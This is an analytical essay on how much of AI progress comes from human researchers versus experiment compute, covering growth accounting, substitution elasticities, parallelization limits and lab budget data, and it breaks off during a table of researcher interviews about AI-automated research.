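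If $r$ were 0.32, explaining AI progress by headcount alone would require a thousand researchers to become 31,000 in one year and nearly a million in two. The number of researchers grew far more slowly than that, so either extra research effort brings far more progress in AI than in the economy as a whole, or people aren't the only cause. If $r$ were 0.83, headcount would still have to grow faster than even Anthropic's did.

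If $r$ is 1.4, the number of researchers must grow about 2.2-fold a year for efficiency to triple annually, which is about how fast OpenAI's total staff has grown since 2023. Other headcounts don't fit as well. The combined staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind grew 1.6- or 1.7-fold in the year to autumn 2025, enough for efficiency to double each year but not to triple. If the field grew only as fast as the number of papers it publishes, efficiency would improve by about 13 percent a year.

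### People get the credit by construction

The match with OpenAI's hiring looks like evidence that researchers explain the speed of AI progress, but it isn't. An analyst who computes $r$ by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of headcount, and then uses it to work out what people contributed, gets

$$r \times g_E = \frac{g_A}{g_E} \times g_E = g_A.$$

In this calculation, growth in the number of researchers explains all of the progress, whatever the data look like. If headcount barely grew, $r$, the progress from each doubling of researchers, comes out large enough to account for all of it.

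The same method could attribute the progress to anything that grows. If the labs' canteens served 1.5 times as many meals each year while efficiency tripled, meals would have an $r$ of 2.7 and would also seem to explain all of the progress.

Leaving out a real cause gives less absurd results, so the error is harder to notice. Suppose that research effort depends equally on people and experiment compute, that headcount grows 1.5-fold a year and compute fourfold, and that the true $r$ is 1. Efficiency then grows about 2.4-fold a year. An analyst who counts only people gets an $r$ of 2.2 and attributes all the growth to them, although they contributed 23 percent of it.

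A similar effect probably influences the software estimates, because computing power grew quickly in the same years. Epoch AI warns that better hardware may have let researchers explore more complex ideas. Nathan Lambert, who has trained open language models, goes further in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, arguing that growing compute is what maintains the pace of progress for now.

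Borrowing an $r$ from another field avoids the circular arithmetic but still assumes that the field's own researchers produced all of its progress. The 1.4 for computer vision credits vision researchers with everything that made vision systems more efficient, including faster chips. Ideas also cross between fields. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research sectors that help one another advance. In such a network, an estimate based on one sector's headcount credits its researchers with progress that came from the other sectors.

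Progress may also increase the number of researchers, because students and companies move into fields that are already advancing fast. Erdil and colleagues looked for something that had changed research effort without affecting progress in any other way, but found nothing suitable even for Stockfish. For AI, a sudden change in visa rules might work if it reduced one lab's hiring without affecting its chips or its rivals.

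None of the estimates in the table isolates what human researchers add. The US figures are consistent with researchers adding nothing, the chess figure measures tests rather than researchers, and the others rest on the assumption that the people counted did everything.

### The duplication penalty

Doubling the number of researchers rarely doubles the speed of research, because they repeat some of each other's work or wait for each other. Rival labs that keep their methods secret are especially likely to pursue the same ideas. In the Jones model, a $\lambda$ below 1 represents these losses.

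With Stockfish's $\lambda$ of 0.39, running ten times as many tests makes progress only about 2.5 times as fast. Erdil and colleagues also cite a 2020 analysis by Tiago Neves Sequeira and Pedro Cunha Neves, which pooled many studies of research and found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra effort.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of $\lambda$ for AI, because we can infer only the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ from steady growth. An $r$ of 0.8 could mean a $\lambda$ of 0.8 and a $\beta$ of 1, or a $\lambda$ of 0.4 and a $\beta$ of 0.5. Doubling the staff brings the same long-run gain with either pair, but at first it makes research 74 percent faster with the larger $\lambda$ and only 32 percent faster with the smaller one. That difference matters a lot to a lab that wants to beat a rival next year.

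A low $\lambda$ might come from declining researcher skill rather than duplicated work. If a field hires its best candidates first, the next thousand researchers will get less done than the first thousand, even if they never repeat anyone's work. Erdil and colleagues point out that dividing research spending by wages may not correct for this. Adjusting the number of researchers for skill would, but nobody has measured skill well enough to do it.

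Researchers can also lose part of their gains without repeating an idea, because different improvements may save the same compute. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, overlap between the changes removed a third of their combined gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. An analyst would see this loss as duplication if separate teams had made the changes at the same time. If one team had made them one after another, the analyst would instead see ideas getting harder to find, which would raise $\beta$.

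### How many researchers can work at once

The Jones model implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast, however small $\lambda$ is. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this can't be right. Doubling a factory's workers and machines can double its output of the same product, but a second copy of an idea is nearly worthless. Extra researchers help only to the extent that a project has separate tasks for them and someone can combine the results.

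Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and repeat. AI research has similar delays. Parts of a training run must wait for earlier parts, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't shorten each run. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results before choosing sensible next steps.

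Trammell therefore adds a ceiling to the model. Useful research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the amount that current tools and organisation can make use of. Better tools raise the ceiling, but developing them is a research problem with its own limits.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, shows how different a ceiling is from a duplication penalty. If workers can share a fraction $p$ of a job and the rest has to happen in sequence, $N$ workers finish it faster by a factor of

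$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/N}.$$

The table compares this rule, for a job that is 90 percent shareable, with a Jones model in which $\lambda$ is 0.5.

| Workers | Speed in the Jones model | Speed under Amdahl's law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 9.9 |

The two are close at 100 workers and far apart at 1,000. An estimate of $\lambda$ from a time when teams were small may therefore be of little use for a lab with thousands of researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a more gradual version, in which a growing research population divides up the easily split tasks first, so each further increase helps less.

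Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than the ceiling has. If so, the ceiling explains little about AI progress so far, while people have done most of the research. It matters more for automated research, because the number of AIs doing research could grow much faster than any human workforce. Trammell distinguishes three outcomes. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual model still holds. If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than the technology itself, progress still accelerates without limit, but it takes longer. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate but can't make it climb indefinitely.

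Hardly anyone has tried to measure the ceiling. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train, and recording how far each group gets in a fixed time. That would separate the limits on working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem. However, the limits are probably tighter for people than for agents, which can share code and experiment logs instantly.

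### Small teams inside large labs

Lambert's *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, published on Interconnects, describes similar limits in human organisations. It is based partly on off-the-record conversations with leaders at frontier labs, so outsiders can't check much of it. Lambert writes that the most successful labs keep their core modelling teams small while the company grows around them. A lab does only a few large pre-training runs a year, and a small group has to decide which new architectures and data go into each one. To Lambert, it seems impossible to spread those decisions over more people.

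Adding researchers can even slow progress. In a large organisation, teams defend their territory, managers push for every group to get something into the final model, and people doing busywork distract from the main goal. Such a lab can produce plenty of good research and still fail to combine it into a good model. The Jones model cannot represent this effect, because in it more effort never slows progress.

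More than 20 people at the research institute Ai2 spent about four months on Lambert's post-training project, Tülu 3, and evaluated around 1,000 versions of their models. Lambert names compute as the main bottleneck, followed by a shortage of people willing to keep running data experiments. More people could often have sped up the exploration, but managing them and combining their data would have been difficult. Now that the methods are public, Lambert estimates that two to four engineers could apply them elsewhere.

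But some work is easy to expand by adding people. Lambert lists acquiring data, building evaluations and connecting models to other software. This weakens the argument that large labs can't use more people, because better data seems to have produced much of the recent gain in efficiency. A lab may gain a lot by hiring another hundred people to improve its data, even if the same five people still decide what goes into the final training run.

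Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* extends the argument to AI agents. Lambert expects a researcher to gain a lot from three or four agents, but thinks few people could find useful work for several hundred every day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. The intuition of the best few researchers and the time experiments take would then limit progress. According to *Lessons from Nathan Lambert*, he still held this view in September 2026, though he expected the cycle of designing and testing experiments to become ten times faster soon.

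Several readers questioned how permanent these limits are. One suggested in the discussion on Interconnects that the limits come from building a single large model, and that labs could avoid them by training parts separately and joining them later. The reader added that Google's Jeff Dean had described such a future. Lambert replied that this is very unlikely to work with current methods, and that building systems out of many small parts would require a very different organisation.

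Another Interconnects reader asked whether the friction is built into research or will fade as models get better at dividing up the work. In Trammell's model it can fade, but only as fast as the tools for dividing up work improve. If a lab's headcount triples every year and its ability to coordinate people only doubles, a growing share of the new researchers will have nothing useful to add.

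## Dividing the credit between people and compute

An analyst who counts only researchers will credit them with all of the progress, so a fair division must also count the compute they used. Economists use growth accounting to split a country's growth between its workers and its machines, and the same method can split AI progress between researchers and the chips that run their experiments.

### Growth accounting with two inputs

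The simplest version assumes that research effort has the form

$$R = L^{w}E^{1-w},$$

where $L$ is labour, $E$ is experiment compute, and $w$ is the elasticity of research effort with respect to labour. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. In logarithmic growth rates it becomes a weighted average,

$$g_R = w\,g_L + (1-w)\,g_E,$$

and people's share of the growth is $w\,g_L$ divided by $g_R$.

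Staff counts and chip data give rough values for the two growth rates. The weight $w$ is harder to find, and analysts usually infer it from budgets. Suppose a lab spends $60 million on researchers and $40 million on experiment compute. One percent more researchers would cost $600,000, and one percent more compute would cost $400,000. If both additions sped up research equally, the lab should move money from salaries to chips, because chips would give the same gain for less. The budget is split optimally only when the gains are in the same proportion as the costs, here 60 to 40. If one percent more of both inputs raises research effort by one percent, the two elasticities add up to 1, so they are 0.6 for researchers and 0.4 for compute.

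Assuming that the elasticities add up to 1 is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues point out that research effort is an index without natural units, so any loss from doing more research at once can be counted in $r$, the returns to research effort. A duplication penalty that applies equally to people and experiments therefore doesn't affect how the credit is divided between them.

Whether labs spend their money sensibly is much less certain. A lab that can't get all the chips it wants would gain more from another dollar spent on compute than on salaries, so its budget would understate compute's elasticity. A shortage of good researchers has the opposite effect. Cunningham and colleagues argue that even when a lab doesn't choose the best mix, its budget still shows what its managers believe about the value of each input.

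Finding $r$ by dividing growth rates is still circular after compute is added. The method now divides all of the credit between people and experiment compute, so ideas from other fields still get none. The experts whom labs pay for training data also get none, unless the analyst counts them as labour.

### Fifty years of American data

In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) applied this kind of model to about five decades of AI research. They measured labour by the number of Americans working as computer systems analysts or computer scientists. For compute, they divided each year's American investment in computers by the price of computing power, added up the results and subtracted depreciation. Falling prices account for almost all of the growth in this measure of compute.

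The weights come from official statistics on the "scientific research and development services" industry. In 2017, pay made up about 80 percent of the industry's value added, which is what it produces minus what it buys from other firms. That gives labour a weight of 0.80 and leaves 0.20 for compute. The share that doesn't go to pay is higher in the US economy as a whole, at about 0.45.

Douglas and Verstyuk then compared the model's predictions with six measures of output. They fixed the weights in advance and estimated only the average level of each series.

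| Measure of output | Observations | R² |
|---|---|---|
| AI patents | 25 | 0.93 |
| AI papers | 26 | 0.88 |
| Chess engine ratings | 22 | 0.79 |
| Their own index of machine learning benchmarks | 14 | 0.73 |
| A language modelling test | 9 | 0.71 |
| An image classification test | 12 | 0.66 |

An R² of 1 would be a perfect fit. These values are respectable for a model with one adjustable number, but they are weak evidence for these weights, because any series that rises steadily at about the right pace would fit reasonably well.

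Douglas and Verstyuk conclude that compute was the main driver of progress because it grew so fast, even though labour has four times its weight. Computing power doubled about every two years, which is logarithmic growth of 0.35 a year. Multiplying this by compute's weight of 0.20 gives a contribution of 0.07 a year, enough to double output every ten years. For labour to contribute as much, the workforce would have had to double every eight years.

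Papers and patents did double about every ten years, and Douglas and Verstyuk present this match as an explanation of the gap between the two rates. The match is exact only if the workforce doesn't grow. If the workforce doubled every 20 years, the same weights would predict that output doubles about every seven years. The actual workforce grew faster than American employment as a whole, though its growth slowed a lot after 2000. The model seems somewhat too steep for papers and patents, which mostly lie above its predictions in the early decades and below them in the last one.

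Benchmark results improved much faster, doubling every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest one explanation, which is that AI took a growing share of all computing, while their model assumes a constant share. Revenue at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was equivalent to 3 percent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18 percent in 2022. If AI's share of computing rose similarly, compute accounts for even more of the progress.

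The weight of 0.80 is a poor guide to a frontier lab, though, because it describes research firms of every kind, most of which need far fewer chips. Douglas and Verstyuk regard 0.20 as an upper limit for compute, since it also covers all other non-pay costs. But it could easily be too low for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all of their compute, because value added excludes services bought from other firms, including cloud computing.

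### Greenblatt's estimate for language models

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, roughly estimated that the number of employees working on the capabilities of large language models had been tripling every year. Their average quality had been falling, he thought, so quality-adjusted labour had perhaps doubled each year. To allow for the duplication penalty, Greenblatt raised the doubling to the power of 0.7, which gives 1.6. On this estimate, a year of hiring was worth about as much as making the existing staff work 1.6 times as fast.

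Greenblatt estimated that compute grew by a factor of four a year, assuming experiment compute had grown in proportion to training compute. The estimate for algorithmic efficiency was a factor of three to four a year.

The weights came from a judgement about the labs, informed by some poll questions, rather than from budgets. Greenblatt guessed that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly once they had adapted. Since $10^{0.4}$ is about 2.5, compute gets a weight of 0.4. Labour gets the remaining 0.6, which was not based on an estimate of how much slower a lab would be with a tenth of its researchers. A later version of Greenblatt's model uses 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute.

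Greenblatt's first calculation contained an error. It divided one year's efficiency gain by one year's growth in inputs,

$$\frac{3.5}{1.6^{0.6}\times 4^{0.4}} \approx 1.52,$$

and multiplied the result by $2^{0.6}$ to conclude that doubling labour would raise algorithmic improvement by a factor of 2.3. A commenter noticed that this answer depends on the length of the period. With two years of the same growth, the factor would be 3.5. Dividing logarithmic growth rates avoids the problem:

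$$r = \frac{\ln 3.5}{0.6\ln 1.6 + 0.4\ln 4} = \frac{1.25}{0.84} \approx 1.5.$$

Doubling labour alone then produces $0.6 \times 1.5 = 0.9$ doublings of efficiency in the long run, a gain of about 1.9-fold. Greenblatt accepted the correction. The correction matters a lot for whether automated research could sustain its own acceleration, but it doesn't change the split of credit between people and compute, because $r$ multiplies both contributions equally.

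Greenblatt didn't calculate people's share, but the same inputs give it. Labour contributes $0.6 \ln 1.6$, or 0.28, of the 0.84 growth in research effort, a 34 percent share. Using raw headcount instead, which tripled, raises labour's contribution to 0.66 out of 1.21, or 54 percent.

Both adjustments that separate these two figures are debatable. If headcount triples every year while quality-adjusted labour only doubles, the average quality of researchers falls by a third each year, to about 30 percent of its original level after three years. A decline this steep can't plausibly last long, because dilution stops once hiring settles at a steady rate.

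Greenblatt's calculation applies the duplication penalty only to people. Experiments also overlap, as they did for the chess engine Stockfish. If the same penalty applies to both, it cancels out, and people's share of the credit is 43 percent when labour doubles every year. With Greenblatt's weights, that seems more reasonable than 34 or 54 percent.

### Where research compute goes

The weight given to experiment compute matters because labs use most of their research compute for work other than final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to final training runs. The rest went to things like trial runs, basic research and producing synthetic data.

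That estimate relies on figures that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. OpenAI listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but the $1 billion was only one year's portion of a cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion. With three years, total R&D compute would be $6 billion and the share spent on final training runs would fall from 9.6 to 8 percent, so this assumption doesn't change the conclusion.

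Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final training runs from the number of operations, how fully the chips were probably used, and rental prices. Final runs took 22.6 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. One video model with a very uncertain cost accounts for about 40 percent of MiniMax's final-run spending, and without that model's family the company's share drops to about 12 percent.

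These are shares of spending. Experiments probably account for a somewhat smaller share of the operations performed, because they tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do. That share would still be large, since experiments and other development work took more than three quarters of the money at all three companies.

Experiment compute and training compute can also grow at different rates, contrary to Greenblatt's assumption. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. An analyst who estimated OpenAI's experiment compute from the training compute of its flagship models would have inferred a decline while R&D compute spending was growing rapidly.

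Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has the best public series for a single lab. It puts OpenAI's computing power at the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Judging by the investor figures, R&D accounted for about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 but only about half in 2025. R&D compute therefore grew roughly threefold in 2025, while the company's total computing power grew 4.5-fold.

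### What the labs' budgets imply

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier labs grows two- to threefold a year and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold, and they round both to three. If labour and experiment compute both triple, research effort triples whatever their weights are, so Cunningham and colleagues can calculate an $r$ of 1 without knowing how the labs divide their budgets.

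However, they can't divide the credit that way. When both inputs grow equally fast, people's share of the growth is the weight $w$, which is unknown. Cunningham and colleagues list the budget shares of researchers, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI research agents among the biggest gaps in the data. Their closest figure for people is a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models.

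Company spending figures suggest a similar conclusion. Epoch AI collected them for MiniMax and Z.ai from their stock market filings, and for Anthropic from press reports. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Staff | Staff as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 25% |
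| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 28% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | At most $2.9 billion | At most 41% |

The figure for Anthropic is a maximum because it includes every expense other than compute. In all three rows, staff costs include people who do no research, which inflates labour's share. R&D compute includes final training runs, which makes the share too low. Excluding those runs, using Denain and Wu's estimates, raises labour's share to about 30 percent at MiniMax and 31 percent at Z.ai. Excluding salespeople and administrators as well would lower the share again.

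A weight of about 0.3 on people is half of Greenblatt's 0.6 and far below Douglas and Verstyuk's 0.80. This weight might be too low for OpenAI or Anthropic, which pay some researchers very large sums. MiniMax and Z.ai trail the leading labs and can copy some of their methods, so they may also need a different mix of people and experiments.

The gap between 0.3 and 0.6 could also arise because labour's share of the budget understates its elasticity. If good researchers are so scarce that a lab has to raise everyone's pay to attract a few more, the lab will stop hiring while another researcher would still be worth much more than their own salary. On the other hand, the researchers whose opinions inform guesses like Greenblatt's may overestimate their own importance. Nothing published so far shows which error is larger.

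AI agents add a third input to the budget. Cunningham and colleagues left them out because agents probably took little of the budget until recently, but they cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026. Anthropic has begun to publish similar figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), AI-driven research took about 12 percent of the company's R&D compute in one week of July. Splitting the credit between only people and compute therefore suits the years up to 2025 better than 2026.

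### How far the answer moves

Research effort affects only the algorithmic part of AI progress, so people's share of all progress also depends on how fast training compute grows. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.5-fold, algorithms contribute 1.25 of the 2.64 yearly growth in the natural logarithm of effective compute, or 47 percent. Multiplying people's share of research effort by 47 percent gives their share of all progress, which is between 16 and 26 percent with Greenblatt's inputs.

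The table repeats this calculation with other assumptions. Experiment compute and training compute both grow fourfold a year in every row.

| Labour growth and weight | Share of growth in research effort | Share of effective compute growth, efficiency 3.5× a year | Share of effective compute growth, efficiency 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6×, weight 0.6 | 34% | 16% | 21% |
| 2×, weight 0.6 | 43% | 20% | 27% |
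| 3×, weight 0.6 | 54% | 26% | 34% |
| 2×, weight 0.3 (Chinese accounts) | 18% | 8% | 11% |
| 3×, weight 0.8 (Douglas and Verstyuk) | 76% | 36% | 47% |

People account for less than half of effective compute growth in every row, even with the highest weight, raw headcount and tenfold efficiency gains. Their share depends more on the weight than on the rate of algorithmic progress. With labour doubling every year, raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.6 multiplies people's share by 2.4, while raising efficiency growth from 3.5-fold to tenfold multiplies it by only 1.3.

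The result for a year like 2025 could be quite different. If training compute didn't grow at all, algorithms would account for the whole increase in effective compute, and Greenblatt's inputs would give people 34 to 54 percent of it. People's share would be higher because the total no longer included growth in training compute, not because researchers did more that year.

These shares also leave out some of the work people do, because the calculation credits the engineering behind larger training runs entirely to compute. But if most of the efficiency gain depends on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, some of what the table credits to research effort may be the result of buying more chips for training.

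An input's share of growth also doesn't measure how much progress would slow if that input stopped growing. With Greenblatt's inputs and an $r$ of 1.5, efficiency growth would eventually slow from 3.5-fold to 2.3-fold a year if hiring stopped and experiment compute kept quadrupling. It would slow further, to 1.5-fold a year, if experiment compute stopped growing while hiring continued. Both results assume that researchers and compute can partly replace each other, as they always can in a Cobb-Douglas function.

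### Which input sped up first

Timing offers a check that depends less on the weights. If progress sped up in 2024, as Epoch's capabilities index suggests, some input should have started growing faster shortly before.

Hiring passes this test, at least at OpenAI, where staff growth rose from about 1.4-fold to 2.2-fold a year in early 2023. But the increase was too small to explain much of the acceleration. With Greenblatt's weights, it would eventually raise the logarithmic growth of efficiency by about 0.28 a year. Matching the index at face value would take an increase of about 2.1. Even at the lower end of Epoch's uncertainty range, where progress sped up only 1.3 times, it would take 0.75, and hiring would account for a little over a third of that. In addition, much of the hiring was for sales and other work outside research.

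Researchers' average skill probably fell, if it changed at all, because a burst of hiring brings in beginners. AI assistants spread at about the right time to have made up for that, but nobody can test whether they did, because there is no yearly measure of researchers' skill or training time.

The evidence on compute is mixed. Epoch's estimates for OpenAI begin at the end of 2023, so they can't show whether its computing power grew more slowly before then. Sales of AI chips suggest that it may have. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Epoch's Josh You finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a faster surge in 2023. Chips take time to install and then contribute to research for years, so a surge in 2023 fits an acceleration in 2024 quite well. But training compute shows no such jump, so if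 experiment compute grew in proportion to it, that growth didn't speed up either.

For compute to explain the rest of the mildest acceleration, its growth would have had to rise by a factor of about 2.2, for example from 1.8-fold to fourfold a year. That could have happened at a lab that had been short of chips. To explain the full acceleration shown by the index, growth in experiment compute would have had to rise more than 20-fold, which is impossible. So either the index exaggerates the change, or something other than the quantity of inputs caused most of it. Reasoning models are an obvious candidate, since one good idea can suddenly raise efficiency without more staff or chips.

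Staff and compute both seem to have surged in 2023, when investors' money paid for more people and chips, so we can't use the order of events to separate their effects on AI progress.

Anthropic's more recent acceleration might allow a better test, because METR had access to the company's internal data. METR attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up in the company's AI research to AI itself. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that this share is too high. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, which gives the company a strong reason to buy more R&D compute. Counting that compute separately lowers AI's share to less than 50 percent. With Greenblatt's newer weights, for instance, a matching increase in compute would account for 45 percent of the combined gain, which would reduce AI's share from 80 percent to 44 percent.

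The argument is plausible, but it relies partly on what Anthropic had an incentive to do. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's compute spending grew about threefold a year. These totals include the cost of serving customers, and an average over three years doesn't show whether research compute grew faster in the final year. Anthropic's estimate of how it divides its R&D compute covers a single week. Monthly figures for the same split since early 2025 would show whether the extra experiments came before or after the faster progress.

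## Whether researchers can make up for a lack of compute

Researchers need hardware to test their ideas, so at some point adding more of them must stop helping. Growth accounting with fixed weights leaves out this limit, because it assumes that a lab can always replace missing chips with people. If researchers and experiment compute have equal weights in a Cobb-Douglas function, a lab that loses three quarters of its compute can restore its research output by quadrupling its staff. With enough researchers, it could maintain that output on a single chip.

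### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become one percent more expensive relative to compute, a lab that wants the same research at the lowest cost will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by $\sigma$ percent. The inputs are substitutes when $\sigma$ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. At zero, the lab must use them in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The Cobb-Douglas production function is the case where $\sigma$ equals 1.

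The general formula, known as a constant-elasticity or CES function, is

$$R = \left[w\,L^{\rho} + (1-w)\,E^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho},$$

where $L$ is labour and $E$ is experiment compute, both measured relative to a starting level of 1. A negative $\rho$ means that they are complements.

For small changes, $\rho$ makes little difference. With equal weights and fixed compute, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by 41 percent under Cobb-Douglas, by 40 percent if $\rho$ is −0.2, and by 33 percent if it is −1. But the error from using fixed weights grows when one input outpaces the other for years. If the number of researchers doubles and experiment compute quadruples every year, compute per researcher grows 32-fold in five years. With a $\rho$ of −0.2, the elasticity for labour then rises from 0.50 to 0.67, because researchers have become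 the scarce input. With a $\sigma$ of 2.6, it falls to 0.11. An analyst who used 0.50 throughout would understate the contribution of researchers in the first case and greatly overstate it in the second.

If researchers and compute are complements, meaning $\rho$ is negative, adding researchers while compute stays fixed can't raise research effort above $(1-w)^{1/\rho}$. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, treats research effort as the pace of progress in AI software. With equal weights and a $\rho$ of −0.2, unlimited labour would make progress at most $0.5^{-5}$, or 32, times as fast.

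Davidson uses equal weights throughout, but the ceiling depends heavily on them. The table adds the weights from Ryan Greenblatt's estimate (0.4 on compute) and from the accounts of two Chinese developers (about 0.7).

| ρ | σ | Ceiling, compute weight 0.4 | Ceiling, weight 0.5 | Ceiling, weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.5× | 2× | 1.4× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 9.9× | 5.7× | 2.4× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 98× | 32× | 5.9× |
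| −0.1 | 0.91 | 9,500× | 1,000× | 35× |

Epoch AI researchers have used a value of about −0.4, from a study of labour and machines in American manufacturing. Davidson says estimates for the wider economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, but he thinks −0.2 to 0 is most likely for AI research. One reason is that the economy-wide estimates usually measure what happens within a year or so, before firms reorganise around a new mix of inputs. They also compare places where the ratio of labour to capital differs only about twofold, and they count extra workers rather than better ones.

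Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee instead of its median one, and their median answer was six times. Better researchers can save compute by choosing more informative experiments, while extra researchers of the same quality mostly add to the queue for chips. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are even roughly right, a lab short of compute gains more from having better researchers than from having more of them.

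### Two opposite estimates from the same labs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate $\sigma$ from the labs' choices. They collected 27 yearly observations of staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

If a lab minimises its costs, the formula implies

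$$\ln\frac{E}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{\text{wage}}{\text{price of compute}} + \text{constant}.$$

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and $\sigma$ measures how strongly the labs responded. If the relative price of compute falls to a tenth, a lab with a $\sigma$ of 0.7 will use five times as much compute per researcher, so its spending on compute relative to wages will halve. With a $\sigma$ of 2.58, it will use 380 times as much compute per researcher, and its spending on compute relative to wages will rise 38-fold.

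Whitfill and Wu's main estimate of $\sigma$ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data, which makes people and compute strong substitutes. They then changed one assumption. A lab that trains bigger models may need bigger experiments too, so they replaced the amount of research compute with the number of experiments it could support near the size of the lab's largest training runs. These experiments have become more expensive relative to wages, because training runs grew faster than compute prices fell. The estimate of $\sigma$ dropped to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.42. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that people and compute can't substitute for each other at all.

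The data are weak for both estimates. Headcounts come from PitchBook and include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu took wages from financial statements for DeepMind until 2023 and for OpenAI until 2018, and filled in the rest from sources such as job postings and Glassdoor. They had no data over time on research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

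That assumption weakens the second estimate most. Training compute appears on both sides of the equation and cancels out, leaving a regression of headcount on prices and training compute. The −0.10 therefore shows only that headcount barely varied with relative prices once training compute is accounted for. The assumption also fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments a lab can run. If people and such experiments had to grow in step, headcount would also have stayed fixed, but OpenAI's staff grew many times over. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

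The first estimate exaggerates how readily labs substitute compute for researchers, because it attributes all of their compute purchases to falling prices. Labs learned during these years that larger models work better, which gave them a reason to buy compute at any price. Whitfill and Wu also note that if the first version were correct, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the answer.

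Much therefore depends on whether researchers need near-frontier experiments. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, written for Epoch AI, Henry Josephson likewise treats whether the main algorithmic improvements carry over from small models to large ones as a crux. Forethought's note argues against a strict need for large experiments. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so fewer near-frontier experiments were possible. If these experiments had been the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but there is no sign that it did.

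Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for an experiment at a given level of capability, so when efficiency doubles, a lab can run twice as many on the same chips. This helps only if the experiments can stay at that level. If they must keep up with the largest model, which uses the same better algorithms on more chips, the number a lab can run doesn't change.

Davidson has since moved further towards the view that labour can easily substitute for compute. In the comments on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion*, the LessWrong version of the note, a reader pointed out that the ratio of labour to compute has already changed by orders of magnitude. The reader argued that if the two were strong complements, one of them should have become a hard bottleneck by now. Davidson found this argument compelling for raw compute, but less so for near-frontier experiments.

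### What researchers at the labs expect

Researchers who run experiments may know more about this than four labs' accounts can show. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked each of them to imagine that 30 AI copies of every employee joined the company, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which would increase cognitive labour 900-fold. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate, and the copies would run on separate chips.

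| Researcher | Progress that would happen in less time | Implied pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 or 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5× to 3× |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3× |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20× |
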